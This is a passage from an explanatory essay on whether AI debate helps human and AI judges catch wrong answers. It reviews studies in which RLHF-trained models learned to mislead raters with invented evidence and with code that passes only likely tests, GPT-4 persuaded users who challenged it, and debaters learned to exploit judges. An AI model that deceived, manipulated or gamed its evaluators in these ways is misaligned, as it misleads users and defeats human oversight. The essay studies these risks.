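Earlier work with AI judges also suggests that debate helps only under some conditions. According to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly. The judges in the story experiments had no other source, so every quotation gave them new information. An engineer who can open the logs herself may gain less from hearing two AI systems argue about them.

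### Training that rewards convincing answers

In consultancy, the model is assigned the wrong answer half the time. AI companies don't do this deliberately, but Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of something that ordinary training might produce. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model give more of the kinds of answer they rate highly. If the raters can't tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one, training will reward both.

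Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using small models that answered questions about long stories or wrote computer programs. During training, an automatic stand-in for human raters scored the answers. It gave programs full marks for passing the two easiest tests, because the researchers had noticed that people usually check code with a few simple tests. People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which.

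After the models were trained, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. People accepted wrong answers to questions about stories 41% of the time before training and 65% after, and a second version of the experiment had a similar result. Approvals of incorrect programs rose by 18 percentage points. The models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty code that passed the tests people were likely to run.

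The reviewers had three minutes for each story question. They could see the story, but it was several thousand words long, and most people would have needed more than ten minutes to read it. So they had to rely to some extent on the model's argument, as the MIT Solve evaluators did.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and disputed the claim that ordinary training had caused the effect. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, they report that the training software cut the stories so short that about 87% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The stand-in for human raters received none of the story. Training could therefore reward the model only for answers that sounded right, and the model could rarely learn to answer correctly.

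The critics then gave both the model and the stand-in the full story, and switched to a newer model that reasoned before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had not improved. Wen's team replied that it had left the information out intentionally, because real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. The critics reran only one of the three versions of the experiment and did not repeat the part with human reviewers, and they accept that rewarding a model for approval creates an incentive to mislead people.

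The critique is strong evidence against treating Wen's figures as typical of commercial models. Even so, the reviewers accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had learned to sound right but lacked what it needed to answer correctly. A company could recreate those conditions by training an AI investigator on incomplete logs and rewarding reports that managers approve without opening the logs.

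### A model that argues back

A reviewer who doubts a report will often question the AI system that wrote it, as the judge does in a consultancy. This may be less useful than it seems. In Khan's experiment, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript.

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, the study behind the phrase "persuasion bombing," examined such questioning at work. Walsh describes the research in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Many asked GPT-4 to justify or clarify its advice.

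When an employee first challenged GPT-4, it gave more statistics to support its original conclusion. If the employee persisted, it apologised, praised the employee's input and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of claims about its own credibility, logical arguments and friendly language. The employee might come away feeling that the advice had held up under hard questioning, although GPT-4 had mainly offered new arguments for the same answer.

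Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports that there were 244 consultants. The 72 may be the ones who challenged GPT-4's answers. Downes objects that the researchers studied the 2023 version of GPT-4 and that the business problem may have had no correct answer. If so, GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong to defend its original recommendation, and a human consultant might have done the same.

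The logs are good evidence of how GPT-4 replied, but weaker evidence of harm. To measure harm, researchers would need to compare people who questioned GPT-4 with people who checked its figures elsewhere, on a problem with a known answer. In these conversations GPT-4 conceded small points but not the large one, which seems to fit only partly with the well-documented tendency of language models to agree with their users.

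Walsh reports two remedies: checking facts outside the chat, and using other AI systems to criticise the first one's output. The second resembles debate with an AI judge, which had mixed results in Carro's experiments. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after it read a debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, although that fall could be due to chance. The most reliable benefit of checking outside the chat is that the contents of a log file don't change in response to an objection.

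### When the true cause is not on offer

In all these human experiments, the judge chose between two answers, one of which was right, but the engineer has no guarantee that either answer she hears is right. Suppose the first AI system blames the update and the second blames a surge in traffic. If the second argues honestly and well, the engineer would correctly conclude that the update is the better explanation of the two. But if she never thinks of the disk, she will be 88% sure of the wrong cause, just as she would have been without the debate. She may even feel more certain, because she has compared the update with an alternative and found it more convincing.

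If one of the two proposed causes is correct in 70% of investigations, and judges pick it 88% of the time in those cases, they will identify the true cause in about 62% of all investigations. Better debaters cannot raise that figure above 70%, because in the other 30% neither side is arguing for the true cause.

A supporter of debate could answer that the engineer has framed the question badly, and that the two sides should argue over whether the update caused the failure. The side arguing that it didn't would not need a complete theory of its own. It could point out that the slow requests fit a failing disk equally well, or that nobody has removed the update to see what happens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a similar arrangement, with a critic that checks an answer instead of defending an assigned alternative. This also makes the comparison fairer, because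 the single adviser no longer has to argue for answers it would not have given.

This addresses the problem of the open list well, but only if the critic can identify what the first system missed. Researchers usually make both debaters from the same model. If both receive the same incomplete logs, or both have learned that an update usually causes the failures that soon follow it, both may fail to mention the disk. According to Carro and colleagues, the critic in that study helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

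Using different models might help. Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges that discussed a debate before judging it. In panels of three copies of one model, the only judge with the right belief abandoned it 26% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong belief abandoned it 18% of the time. Panels of different models showed the reverse pattern, although in panels of three the reversal itself could be due to chance. The study mixed models among the judges, not the debaters. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personalities, so the benefit may not come from the models alone. Different models can also share an error if they all rely on the same faulty record.

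*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses another problem, that a human judge may be unable to follow a long argument between experts. It proposes that the AIs try to settle their disagreement together, using methods borrowed from mediation, so that less depends on a person catching a mistake. Mediation does not help when the AIs share an error, though, because they have no disagreement to settle.

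### The cost to a correct report

A rival account can also mislead readers when the first report is right. The second AI system must argue against the report anyway, and readers may take the disagreement as a sign that the evidence is evenly balanced.

Rahman's figures roughly measure this false balance. Among judges who started with the right answer, 10% switched to the wrong one after hearing a single adviser who agreed with them. After a debate, between 12% and 20% switched, depending on how confident they had been. The increase is modest and could be due to chance. When a single adviser argued against the right answer, 51% gave it up.

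The loss matters more when the AI system is usually right. Suppose it gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and people respond to one adviser or to a debate as they did in Rahman's experiment.

| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 900) | 756 | 630 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 100) | 63 | 30 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 793 | 700 |

Debate halves the number of wrong answers that people accept, but it also leads them to reject 126 more right answers. On accuracy alone, the single adviser does better whenever it is right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is the better choice here if accepting a wrong answer does about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, as it easily could before an armed boarding.

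The calculation probably underestimates debate. People might learn to trust a single adviser that is usually right, and then accept more of its wrong answers as well as more of its right ones. A real system could also tell the judge which answer it rates as more likely before the debate begins, whereas Rahman's debaters presented the two sides as equals. No experiment described here has tested that arrangement with people.

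Supporters of debate also expect this drawback to shrink as debaters improve. When Khan and colleagues made their AI debaters more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate, because the added skill helped the side with the right answer more. The same judges became less accurate when a consultant, which argues alone, was made more persuasive. If this holds for people, a single report will become more likely to mislead them as models improve, and debate will become more useful.

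Recent evidence on people gives some reason for doubt. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that arguing for the truth gave language models less of an advantage than it gave human persuaders. People who were confident of the truth resisted false arguments better, but among those who were unsure, models were equally persuasive whether they argued for the truth or for a falsehood. People usually consult an AI system about things they are unsure of. However, the models in those conversations had no opponent to expose their false arguments.

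The opponent also needs evidence that the judge can trust. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer is right. The CIA's meeting about Curveball was a debate of sorts, but nobody there could question him. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that even when the evidence is true, a debater can present it in a way that steers the judge's interpretation. For example, one debater could say "the failures began four minutes after the update" and the other "the update ran for four minutes without a failure" about the same log.

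Some supporters of debate are more interested in using it to train models than in helping a reader with one report. A model trained against an opponent that exposes weak claims may stop making them, which would make even a single report safer to read. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues as the first evidence for this. In that study, models trained through debate were less likely to exploit flaws in how they were scored than models trained on ordinary AI feedback. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made an AI judge more accurate on mathematical problems, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.
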